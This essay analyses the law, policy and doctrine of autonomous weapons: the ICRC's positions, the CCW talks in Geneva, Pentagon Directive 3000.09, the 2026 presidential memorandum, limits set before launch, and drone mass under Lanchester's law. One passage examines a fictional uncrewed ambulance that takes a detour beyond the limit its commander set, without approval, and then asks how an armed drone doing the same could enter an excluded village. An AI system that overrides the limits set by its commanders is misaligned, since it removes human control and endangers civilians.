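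The ICRC prefers to define an attack narrowly, as each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, whether with one strike or several at once. By that definition, the formation has made about 60 attacks. The ICRC makes an exception for strikes that serve one larger aim, such as destroying the radars of an air-defence system. A commander may then judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation, provided that the operation is a finite event with defined limits. The exception is reasonable, but a staff that wanted to use it could describe many operations as attacks on one system.

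The ICRC also holds that each of these attacks begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last time a human assessment is certain to be possible. On this view, a commander who activates the formation begins some 60 attacks at once and must already have judged them all. The ICRC can therefore require human judgement for every attack without requiring 60 approvals. The ICRC (2021) had earlier justified its limits on time, area and scale as a way to enable human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack". Tighter limits reduce the number of situations a commander has to foresee.

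A swarm's behaviour is harder to foresee because its members divide the work among themselves. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the law treats an attack as the result of one discrete decision, whereas a swarm's choices arise from interactions among many sensors and machines. The ICRC thinks that commanders may be able to predict the behaviour of complex swarms only as probabilities, and that swarms based on machine learning would probably be illegal in any circumstances. That seems too sweeping, because artillery shells also scatter according to probabilities and armies fire them lawfully. Gunners, however, have measured that scatter and know that it surrounds a point they chose. A swarm's users would need comparable knowledge of its behaviour, and that knowledge would have to remain reliable when an enemy was trying to confuse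 the machines.

### Responsibility and dignity

In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan, Ramos had radio intercepts, reports from his snipers and confirmation from a machine-gun team that all indicated the enemy's position. He authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

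When a machine selects the target, it is harder to hold a person criminally responsible for a death. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law ties guilt to intent. People who launch an autonomous drone choose a category of target, such as fuel tanks, and may neither intend nor foresee the death of someone sheltering nearby. If the drone has lost its communications link, nobody may ever learn what its sensors detected.

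Others reply that commanders already answer for the weapons they launch, including for any precautions they neglected. That deals well enough with a reckless commander who sends a poorly tested drone into a town, but not with a careful one whose drone fails in a way nobody foresaw. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would impose enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable. Those measures would help the victims of such a failure, and they do not depend on a person approving each strike. Approval does let investigators identify who authorised a strike, but that person may have had ten seconds to decide from a blurred picture.

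The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert's objection that anti-personnel weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Roughly, the argument is that killing a person is a grave act even when lawful, and whoever does it should recognise the victim as a human being and have a reason to kill them. A machine that matches a body to a sensor profile does not recognise the victim in this way, and the person who launched it did not know whom it would kill, so no human being has considered the victim. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that must not be crossed, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon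 systems* (2023).

Artillery crews have always killed people they could not see. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the crew at least chose to fire on whoever was at that place at that time. Tanks are harder to reconcile with the argument. The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank even though the attack is likely to kill the crew, and nobody considers those soldiers as individuals either. The legal argument better explains why tanks and infantry differ, because a tank's status as a lawful target is much more stable.

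The ICRC's precedent for the anti-personnel ban is landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. States first tried to limit mines through a 1996 protocol that required fencing, monitoring and restrictions on how long they stayed active. A year later most states decided that this was not enough and banned mines that a person triggers, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC concedes that some military powers have been reluctant to give up mines before their rivals do. It therefore prefers to ban weapons before anyone fields them, as states did with blinding lasers. It may be too late to do this for autonomous weapons that attack people, since such drones have reportedly begun to kill.

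### From "meaningful human control" to "human judgement and control"

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a button without the information or time to refuse does not really control the weapon. Diplomats took up the subject in Geneva the following year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal meetings before the treaty's members set up a formal expert group in 2016. The members decide by consensus, so any wording must be acceptable to the United States and Russia as well as to the states that want a ban.

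In 2019 the expert group agreed that human judgement was "essential" for compliance with the law. In 2022 a group of 70 states spoke of "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control", according to an article on The Cove about commanders who must act on AI recommendations. Australia did not join them. The article compares the terms used by Australia's allies: the US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy promises meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement".

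The expert group's later phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is a similar mixture, joining the American "judgement" to the campaigners' "control". It drops "meaningful", which critics could use to argue that a government's control was too weak. "Context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary, so that a machine in a city could need closer supervision than one in mid-ocean. This flexibility is sensible, but it also lets each government decide what its own context requires.

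The July 2026 draft report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts contained a paragraph on human judgement and control with four specific measures. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them and welcomed a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. But the draft had no ban on anti-personnel weapons, and it no longer included the December 2025 text's restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed wording to fill both gaps, including a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

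### Geneva and Shenzhen

The expert group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The dispute then moved to whether states should turn the group's work into a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes two plans. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft treaty text in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of two years, with a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

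The conference in Geneva accepted neither plan. On 21 November it gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, also counts states that were only open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward.

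The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. On 3 December the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel weapons. The campaign has wide support, but some of the states best able to build the weapons oppose binding rules. A treaty without them would bind its members and might influence other states, as the mine ban did, but it would not govern a war between major powers.

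The American and Chinese leaders also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that they agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that President Trump spoke of a need for some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even if Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement is compatible with nearly every position on how much control is enough, because a commander who authorises 100 machines and then stops supervising them has still been "involved".

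### Objections and replies

Final approval by a person can catch things that earlier stages cannot, such as a family that has just walked into the yard. Some critics think it comes too late to matter. Intelligence staff have done most of the work by the time an operator sees a target, as Ekelhof found in NATO's procedures, and the operator can do little except trust them. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, similarly describes target selection as a series of stages that progressively narrow a pool of candidates. This is compatible with the ICRC's position, which is that people should collect and check information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. The critics' objection is a good reason to regulate the earlier stages as well, but not to abolish final approval.

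Speed is a harder problem. The Cove's article imagines an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended, with 30 seconds for legal advice. In a battle between large formations, the officer could have even less time. The ICRC argues that choosing a fast weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions. If another weapon would allow a person to intervene and spare civilians, and using it is feasible, the attacker may have to use it. But against an enemy whose machines attack without waiting for human approval, a commander will often say that the slower weapon is not feasible. The Cove's article offers a more practical answer, which is to have a second person authorise strikes that carry a higher risk to civilians. That would reserve the slowest checks for the strikes that most need them. Experiments on automation bias can partly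 answer whether a person who approves the remaining strikes in seconds is exercising judgement.

Ramos's own story raises another difficulty, because a human made the mistake. He thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented it, and he wants such software to inform the person who decides. He would keep that person because, he argues, close combat requires an understanding of intent. A figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, and he believes that more data and computing power will not teach a machine to judge which. He supports this with examples rather than tests. His account of machines' current weakness is plausible, but it is a poor basis for predicting that the weakness is permanent.

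Jamming causes the most trouble for a rule that a human must approve every strike, because a drone that needs approval is wasted when its link fails. Supporters of the rule can only accept the loss or look for links that are harder to jam, such as the fibre-optic cables that some drones trail behind them. The ICRC is more flexible and would let a drone continue without a link if it attacks only objects that are military by nature, stays within strict limits and disables itself afterwards. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once a drone is jammed, only the choices made before launch remain, and that nobody may be able to check the result. Both objections also apply to the weapons the ICRC would permit. For a jammed drone hunting tanks, the ICRC's position comes close to "meaningful human command", the proposal by Hepworth and colleagues that puts more weight on what a commander decides before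 launch.

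## The case for setting limits before launch and delegating within them

A drone that has lost its communications link can follow only the instructions it already carries. In the QOSHE essay, David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan base a doctrine of command on this constraint. They expect uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels to fight in formations as large as a battalion, coordinating among themselves faster than any staff could direct them, and they warn that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". They therefore argue that commanders should make their main decisions before launch, in terms exact enough for software to carry out. After launch, the machines choose among the actions the commander has authorised. Petraeus and Flanagan call this "autonomy from launch" and say that it exists only in an early form so far.

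### An order that software can follow

Under the essay's proposal, commanders would specify what counts as success, which actions the machines may and may not take, where and for how long they may operate, what they may attack, when they must abort, and what they should do in conditions nobody anticipated. The essay's one worked example, about armoured vehicles in a corridor, is much shorter than a complete order would have to be. In the version below, everything except the corridor and the 500-metre rule for hospitals and schools is invented.

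| Part of the order | Instruction | What the machines still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Keep enemy armour from reaching the bridge before dawn | Which vehicles to attack first, and from where |
| Area and time | A corridor 8 km by 2 km, from 4 a.m. to 6 a.m. | Where to search and when to strike |
| Permitted targets | Moving armoured vehicles | Whether an object is an armoured vehicle |
| Forbidden actions | Attacking stationary vehicles; damaging the bridge | Whether a vehicle that has paused counts as stationary |
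| Human confirmation | Any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school | Nothing, if the map is up to date |
| Abort conditions | Civilian traffic on the road | Whether the traffic is civilian |
| Lost contact | Keep attacking, but leave alone any target that needs confirmation | How long to wait for a reply |

The last instruction settles whether the machines may fire when they cannot get confirmation, which the essay leaves open. Suppose a jammer cuts the link and a tank then drives past the school. If the machines hold fire, the enemy can protect its tanks by jamming and staying close to schools. If they fire anyway, the confirmation rule fails just when no human is watching. Petraeus and Flanagan want fail-safes programmed in advance, which suggests they would have the machines hold fire and accept that some tanks will get through.

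The 500-metre rule also makes the doctrine much less useful in cities than in open country. A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 0.79 square kilometres, and the corridor covers 16, so one school in the middle of the corridor puts about 5 percent of it under human confirmation. Ten schools and clinics would put about half of it under confirmation if their circles did not overlap. In a town, the order would come close to requiring approval of every strike, and a force that had counted on fighting through jamming would have to stop, which may well be the right result.

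This doctrine saves the force time. In an ordinary operation, a staff prepares options, the commander weighs them and issues orders, and subordinates relay the orders to pilots. They repeat these steps for each opportunity that appears. Under the doctrine, people still take all of these steps, but only once, before launch.

Petraeus and Flanagan keep some decisions for people in every kind of conflict: when to escalate, how to deal with the population, and whether a strike serves or undermines political aims. They argue that no algorithm can judge whether an attack will make more enemies than it kills. A commander can reserve decisions about escalation fairly easily, for example by forbidding strikes across a border. Judging the political value of a strike is harder to reserve for people, because that value often depends on the strike's details, and under this doctrine nobody reviews most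 strikes beforehand. A commander can judge the political effect only of whole categories of strikes, such as attacks on armour in a particular valley on a particular night.

The doctrine would also require commanders to learn how their machines behave when a sensor fails, and to rely on software engineers and data scientists as much as on traditional staff. The essay notes that the Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 and delivered hundreds, and that revising core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months. Petraeus and Flanagan suggest letting regional commanders issue provisional guidance in the meantime. This seems sensible while the Pentagon is still setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent describes.

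### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues reach a similar position starting from the doctrine of mission command. They object that "meaningful human control" assumes close supervision, which sacrifices the speed of autonomous machines and gives the enemy a communications link to attack. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. Under it, the commander states the purpose and the limits, the machine decides how to act within bounds that engineers have tested and certified, and the unit answers for the result through its ordinary chain of command. That term comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives" modelled on the documents in which patients record their wishes in case they become too ill to express them.

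In 2020, Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command a machine could meet. In their chapter, Hepworth and colleagues include his four "Yes and No" verdicts ("mixed" in the table below) and change all four to "yes".

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Mixed | Yes, in the form of "functional confidence" |
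| Commander's intent | Mixed | Yes |
| Mission orders | Mixed | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Mixed | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They keep their rating for mutual trust at "No" because a commander can gain confidence in a machine but the machine cannot trust the commander. They do not think this prevents effective teamwork. But soldiers who trust their commander can still question an order. A lieutenant who receives a strange order may ask whether the commander has seen the refugees on the road, and must refuse an order that is plainly unlawful. A machine that only checks whether an action is within its bounds provides neither safeguard.

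The upgrades are based on a story that Hepworth and colleagues present as fiction. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, and the commander sends the casualty to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes. The commander picks a partly covered track, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and requires it to report before any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. Dust on the track reveals the vehicle's position, so it slows down, adding 2 or 3 percent, and continues without reporting. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the shortest detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

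Hepworth and colleagues treat this as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance they are surely right. On a 40-minute journey, the vehicle exceeded its limit by less than a minute to save a life. But it did so while out of contact, because it put the mission's purpose above the limit. If a drone hunting armour in the corridor did the same, it might follow a column 200 metres past the boundary, into the village that the commander had drawn the boundary to exclude. Petraeus and Flanagan would want that boundary to hold whatever the mission's purpose. Mission command lets subordinates depart from a plan, so a designer who adapts it for weapons has to specify which instructions a weapon may depart from and which are absolute.

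### SYNTHComm

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that human approval just before a strike comes too late. By then, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person chooses from whatever options remain. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes the software attractive. Annett and Giordano therefore propose building the commander's preferences into the software so that these influence every automated decision, a model they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm.

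The model borrows from signal processing. It describes a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where the frequency f stands for how quickly something changes. The commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the aim of the campaign change slowly, so they sit at the low end. Reactions to a new radar contact or a sudden gap in the enemy line sit at the high end. A weighting function, W(f), sets how strongly each part of the spectrum influences what the machines do, and the result is the behaviour that actually occurs, S(f). In its simplest form:

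S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

It works like the equaliser on a stereo, with the formation's standing objective as the low frequencies and fresh contacts as the high ones. Suppose that the software would normally give each a weight of 1. Near a town, the commander could leave the objective at 1 and cut fresh contacts to 0.2, so the machines would keep to the plan and pass up most sudden opportunities. Over open sea, the commander could raise the weight on fresh contacts again. Annett and Giordano want to add fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics that deals in degrees instead of yes or no, so that authority can shift gradually between people and machines.

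Petraeus and Flanagan's limits take effect once, at launch, whereas these weights keep adjusting as conditions change, which helps when a battle does not go to plan. But a low weight only makes an action rarer, so a commander who wants no attacks on a hospital needs a prohibition. Sorting behaviour by speed is also risky, because software that plays down fast-changing information near a town might play down a child running into the road along with the tempting target, and the child ought to override everything else. Annett and Giordano would let the system amplify some fast reactions and dampen others, but somebody must still tell it which to amplify, and their essay reports no test of whether a commander can do so.

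### Directive 3000.09

American policy already permits much of what these writers want. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The central rule of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is that designers must let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

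This does not mean that a person must approve each attack, although many people think it does. Michael Horowitz writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that no such requirement exists, and he is a good source because he worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. Pentagon officials have sometimes added to the confusion. When NOTUS covered the subject in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026, the department's statement was that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe practice accurately, but the directive does not require it. A commander who sets the limits for the corridor and then loses contact may well have exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

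The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator before continuing. The ambulance in the story by Hepworth and colleagues asked for instructions but continued without receiving any. The directive would not cover the ambulance, which was unarmed, but an armed vehicle that did the same during an attack would break the rule.

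Designers must put hardware and software through rigorous verification and realistic testing. Autonomous weapons generally also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023 that a new working group would gather information for the reviewers without changing who approves a weapon. Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised guns that defend crewed ships and bases against fast attacks. The 2023 version extended that last exemption to supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which could matter a good deal as such fleets grow.

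The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much effect the review has. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic found no sign, after the 2023 revision, that this had changed. The Pentagon declined to comment when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons. Ten years without a review could reflect great restraint, or definitions so narrow that hardly any weapon meets them.

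Critics and officials have drawn opposite conclusions from the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the waivers and left key terms ambiguous. Lawfare describes how some leaders in the department saw the review as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons, and Horowitz recalls in War on the Rocks that many officials believed the policy banned them. The revision was supposed to clear this up. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official account, says the directive's core stayed the same.

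The 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered weapons that attack without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version says only "an operator", but this change is less alarming than it looked because the directive still defines an operator as a person.

Even good rules work only if people follow them. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, on Pentagon projects that included weapons with target recognition. Officials conceded that such projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

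### The presidential memorandum and the update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. In January, Hegseth had already told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took that order to imply a reassessment of the Pentagon's earlier restraints.

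The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. A December 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public.

The memorandum outlines only in general terms what an update should contain. The update should respect the chain of command and fit the administration's policy that AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum does not repeat the directive's phrase about human judgement. Limits that a commander sets before launch fit its definition of steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. But it defines controllability as the ability to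 monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which nobody can do once jamming has cut the link to a drone. Read strictly, the memorandum would rule out the weapons that Petraeus and Flanagan think will win wars. The Pentagon is unlikely to read it that way, and an update could specify whether limits loaded in advance count as control.

The memorandum is firmer about suppliers. It requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or block its use, and it requires agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. Coming after the dispute with Anthropic, these rules are fairly clearly meant to let officers set limits on a weapon in advance while preventing the company that wrote its software from doing so.

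A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision, especially one that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. According to a statement from his office, his questions included how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and whether the department had considered that an enemy might deliberately provoke an accident so that allies would close their bases and airspace to US forces. An enemy who learns what makes a formation attack could lure it into an attack that loses the United States an ally, a danger that discussions of preset limits tend to overlook.

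Congress is also writing rules. The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, and the research institute LawAI notes that committee drafts of the 2027 defence authorisation bill address autonomous weapons policy. Committee drafts often change before both chambers agree on a text, but a statute would be much harder to undo than a directive. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, and the president has now asked the Pentagon to reconsider the current one every year.

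### British and NATO policy

Allied policies leave similar room for preset limits. An article on coalition rules in The Cove compares the American wording with JSP 936, the British defence ministry's rulebook on dependable AI. In its broader AI policy of 2022, the ministry opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It explains that this involvement could be real-time supervision, or control through the parameters that people set for the system. Britain therefore accepts that a commander might exercise human control entirely before launch.

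NATO agreed six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Governability, the most directly relevant to delegation, calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A timer that shuts a drone down after an hour would help to satisfy this without a communications link, but it could not stop a misbehaving drone before the hour was up. The principles cover all military uses of AI, from logistics to targeting, and set no thresholds, so each member decides for itself how much control a given weapon needs.

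### What counts as the weapon

All these rules depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the CSIS paper, want the American definition to cover orchestration software. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarises their argument that the definition is now based only on what the munition does. Bondar and Mande would treat the whole software-run kill chain as one weapon system and change doctrine, tactics and training to match. They consider the ordered update important only if it makes these changes.

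The directive's exclusions support their argument. It does not cover unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides manually, or any autonomous system that is not a weapon. Suppose an unarmed reconnaissance drone films a truck, orchestration software identifies the truck and assigns it to a crew, and a pilot flies an FPV drone into it without questioning the assignment. The reconnaissance drone is unarmed, the software is not a weapon, and the FPV drone is arguably a manually guided munition. The directive may therefore not apply to any part of the process, even though software chose who would be killed.

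Their remedy would be hard to carry out. A munition has a fixed design that engineers can test, whereas orchestration software changes constantly and behaves differently with each new sensor or drone a unit connects. If every significant update needed senior review, a force could not keep up with an opponent that updates its software every two weeks. If updates were exempt, the approval would soon apply to software that nobody was using. Officials would also have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. A shared map influences targeting too, but few people would want generals to review every change to it.

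Noah Tan, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), favours a smaller revision that would keep the directive's framework and tighten its definitions, partly because some weapons count as semi-autonomous through policy alone. A drone may be able to search for tanks and attack them by itself, while its operating rules require the crew to select each target first. The directive classifies the drone by its intended use, so it skips senior review. If a commander facing heavy jamming then changes the rules, the crew has an autonomous weapon that no senior official has reviewed, even though its hardware hasn't changed.

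The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. If a commander picks out one column of vehicles from a reconnaissance video and sends drones after it, that is probably a target group. If the commander authorises attacks on any armour that enters the corridor in the next two hours, the machines are selecting the targets. Orders such as "the armoured battalion now leaving the town" fall in between, and a staff in a hurry has an incentive to describe its order as semi-autonomous because that requires less review.

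Tan's approach is more practical for weapons, because testers can determine what a drone can do and ask for review on that basis. It would do little about orchestration software that directs human pilots, where Bondar and Mande have found a gap. The Pentagon could adopt both approaches by classifying munitions by what they can do and writing separate rules for software that assigns targets. It could require such software to record the basis for each target assignment and to leave the crew enough time and information to reject the target.

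### What the commander cannot foresee

The chief objection to every version of this doctrine is that commanders cannot foresee what their machines will meet. The order for the corridor permits attacks on moving armoured vehicles, but armies also use armoured vehicles as ambulances, which the law protects, and a thermal camera may not pick up a painted red cross at four in the morning. An instruction to hold fire in unanticipated conditions works only if the machine can detect that something is unusual, and its sensors would register the ambulance as an ordinary target in an ordinary place.

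Supporters can reply that a commander only has to keep the range of possible events small, not predict each one. Suppose that machines in the corridor run into something the order did not provide for once in every 100 square kilometres searched for an hour. Searching 16 square kilometres for two hours would then bring an expected 0.32 such encounters and, if they occur independently, a 27 percent chance of at least one. Halving both the area and the time cuts the chance to about 8 percent. The rate is invented, but at any fixed rate the chance falls as the area and time shrink, which explains why supporters of preset limits, as well as the ICRC, ask for small areas and short missions.

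The enemy's tanks still have to be stopped, so the commander now needs four authorisations instead of one to search the same ground for the same two hours, and the expected number of surprises over the whole operation is again 0.32. The commander gains only by basing each new authorisation on something learned since the last one, such as a report that ambulances are on the road. That requires working links, or at least drones that return, and time for people to examine the information. Tighter limits therefore make the doctrine more dependent on the communication and deliberation it was meant to do without.

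Supporters do better to compare this with approval at the last moment. An operator with ten seconds and the same thermal picture would probably miss the red cross as well. A planner with an afternoon could ask whether the enemy uses armoured ambulances, find out which road leads to the field hospital, and exclude it. When a planner can foresee the danger, the decision before launch is often better informed. A person watching at the moment of attack is better placed to respond to events the planner did not foresee, such as a convoy turning around or a crew climbing out with their hands up. A commander can get some of both advantages by keeping communication links wherever possible and requiring confirmation only where surprises would do most harm, as the 500-metre rule does.

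None of this accounts for an enemy who works out what the order is and adapts to it. A driver who learns that the machines ignore stationary vehicles will stop when he hears them and drive on once they have passed. The commander can change the order for the next launch, but not for machines already out of contact.

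## The case for outthinking an opponent with large numbers of machines

A driver who has worked out what a formation of drones will ignore can get past it. Some strategists think the remedy is to use so many machines, working together in so many different ways, that an opponent can't work out the force's behaviour in time. They value machine mass, the strength that comes from large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, as a way to outthink an opponent as well as outgun it. Their argument starts with mathematics about firepower from the First World War.

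### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for a battle in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Say that Blue has B machines, each of which destroys b enemy machines a minute, and Red has R machines, each of which destroys r. Then:

Red's losses per minute = b × B

Blue's losses per minute = r × R

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that b × B² − r × R² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, Blue wins, and if it is zero, the two sides shrink to zero together. A side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each machine multiplied by the square of the number of machines.

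With 1,000 Blue machines against 500 Red ones, the squares are 1,000,000 and 250,000, so each Red machine must be four times as effective as a Blue one to make the sides equal. The factor is four rather than two because Blue has twice as many machines firing at half as many targets. If all the machines are equally effective, Blue destroys all 500 Red machines and has about 866 left, the square root of the difference between the squares (750,000).

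The RAND Corporation applied the law to robotic fighters in a 2026 report, which ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises. In RAND's example, 950 cheap drones meet 300 autonomous jets that are each nine times as lethal. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. RAND's analysts think this is about as large a lead in quality as anyone could have over a capable opponent. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost as much as 202 J-20s.

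The drones win only if the jets stay and fight all of them at once. If the jets chose their fights well enough to lose one aircraft for every nine drones they destroyed, they would eliminate all 950 drones and lose about 106 aircraft.

Atkinson, Kress and MacKay list three more assumptions that do not hold in real battles: nobody wastes fire on targets already destroyed, each side can use all its forces from the start, and the loser fights until it has nothing left. If Blue's 1,000 machines arrive in two waves of 500, the first wave and Red's equally good 500 destroy each other, and Blue finishes with 500 machines instead of the 866 it would have if all 1,000 fought from the start. The single figure for effectiveness is also suspect. Reynolds and Watling (2026), in *Measuring Lethality*, warn that one number for lethality can hide the variables it depends on, which for a drone would include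 the jamming that day and how quickly it finds a target.

Lanchester's square law fits one-way attack drones worst, because each drone can attack only once. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, writes that Lanchester had in mind guns that keep firing, whereas drones attack in salvos, as missiles do. If one in ten hits, 1,000 drones make 100 hits and 2,000 make 200. Doubling the force therefore doubles the damage, but under the square law it would quadruple the force's strength. The law is a better guide to machines that survive to shoot again, such as robotic fighters.

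### Precise mass

For most of the twentieth century, armed forces had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. Fewer than 20 percent of bombs in the Second World War fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. The United States later chose fewer, more accurate weapons, and for decades hardly any other country could do the same. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, uses the term "precise mass" for what has replaced that choice. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) define it in *Stealth and Scale* as comparatively cheap, accurate uncrewed systems that forces can use in large numbers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he cites Ukraine, the Red Sea and the conflict between Israel and Iran as evidence that war has already changed in this way.

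Cheap electronics made the change possible. Davis calculates that a satellite navigation receiver costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980. He also compares the first-person-view drone with the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. A Javelin costs more than 130 times as much as one drone, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the drones achieve 13 times as much for the money. His comparison doesn't count the three to six people each drone strike can occupy.

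Horowitz and Schwartz put most weight on what an attack costs the defender. A force that sends 100 drones at $50,000 each spends $5 million. If the defender shoots down 85 of them with one $1 million missile each, the missiles cost $85 million, and 15 drones still get through. These prices are round numbers within the range that Horowitz and Schwartz describe. They consider a success rate of 10 or 20 percent affordable for the attacker. The attacker's advantage shrinks once defenders find cheaper weapons. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 35,000 fixed-wing drones in August 2026, which would be unaffordable with million-dollar missiles.

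Horowitz and Schwartz recommend combining cheap machines with other forces, not replacing those forces. They expect submarines and stealthy aircraft to survive because an enemy must find a target before it can destroy it with large numbers of machines. A more sceptical modelling study in Small Wars Journal (2026) concludes that cheap FPV-type drones suit some campaigns much better than others. Ukraine's drones, for example, fly short distances from prepared positions, so they would not help a navy in the western Pacific.

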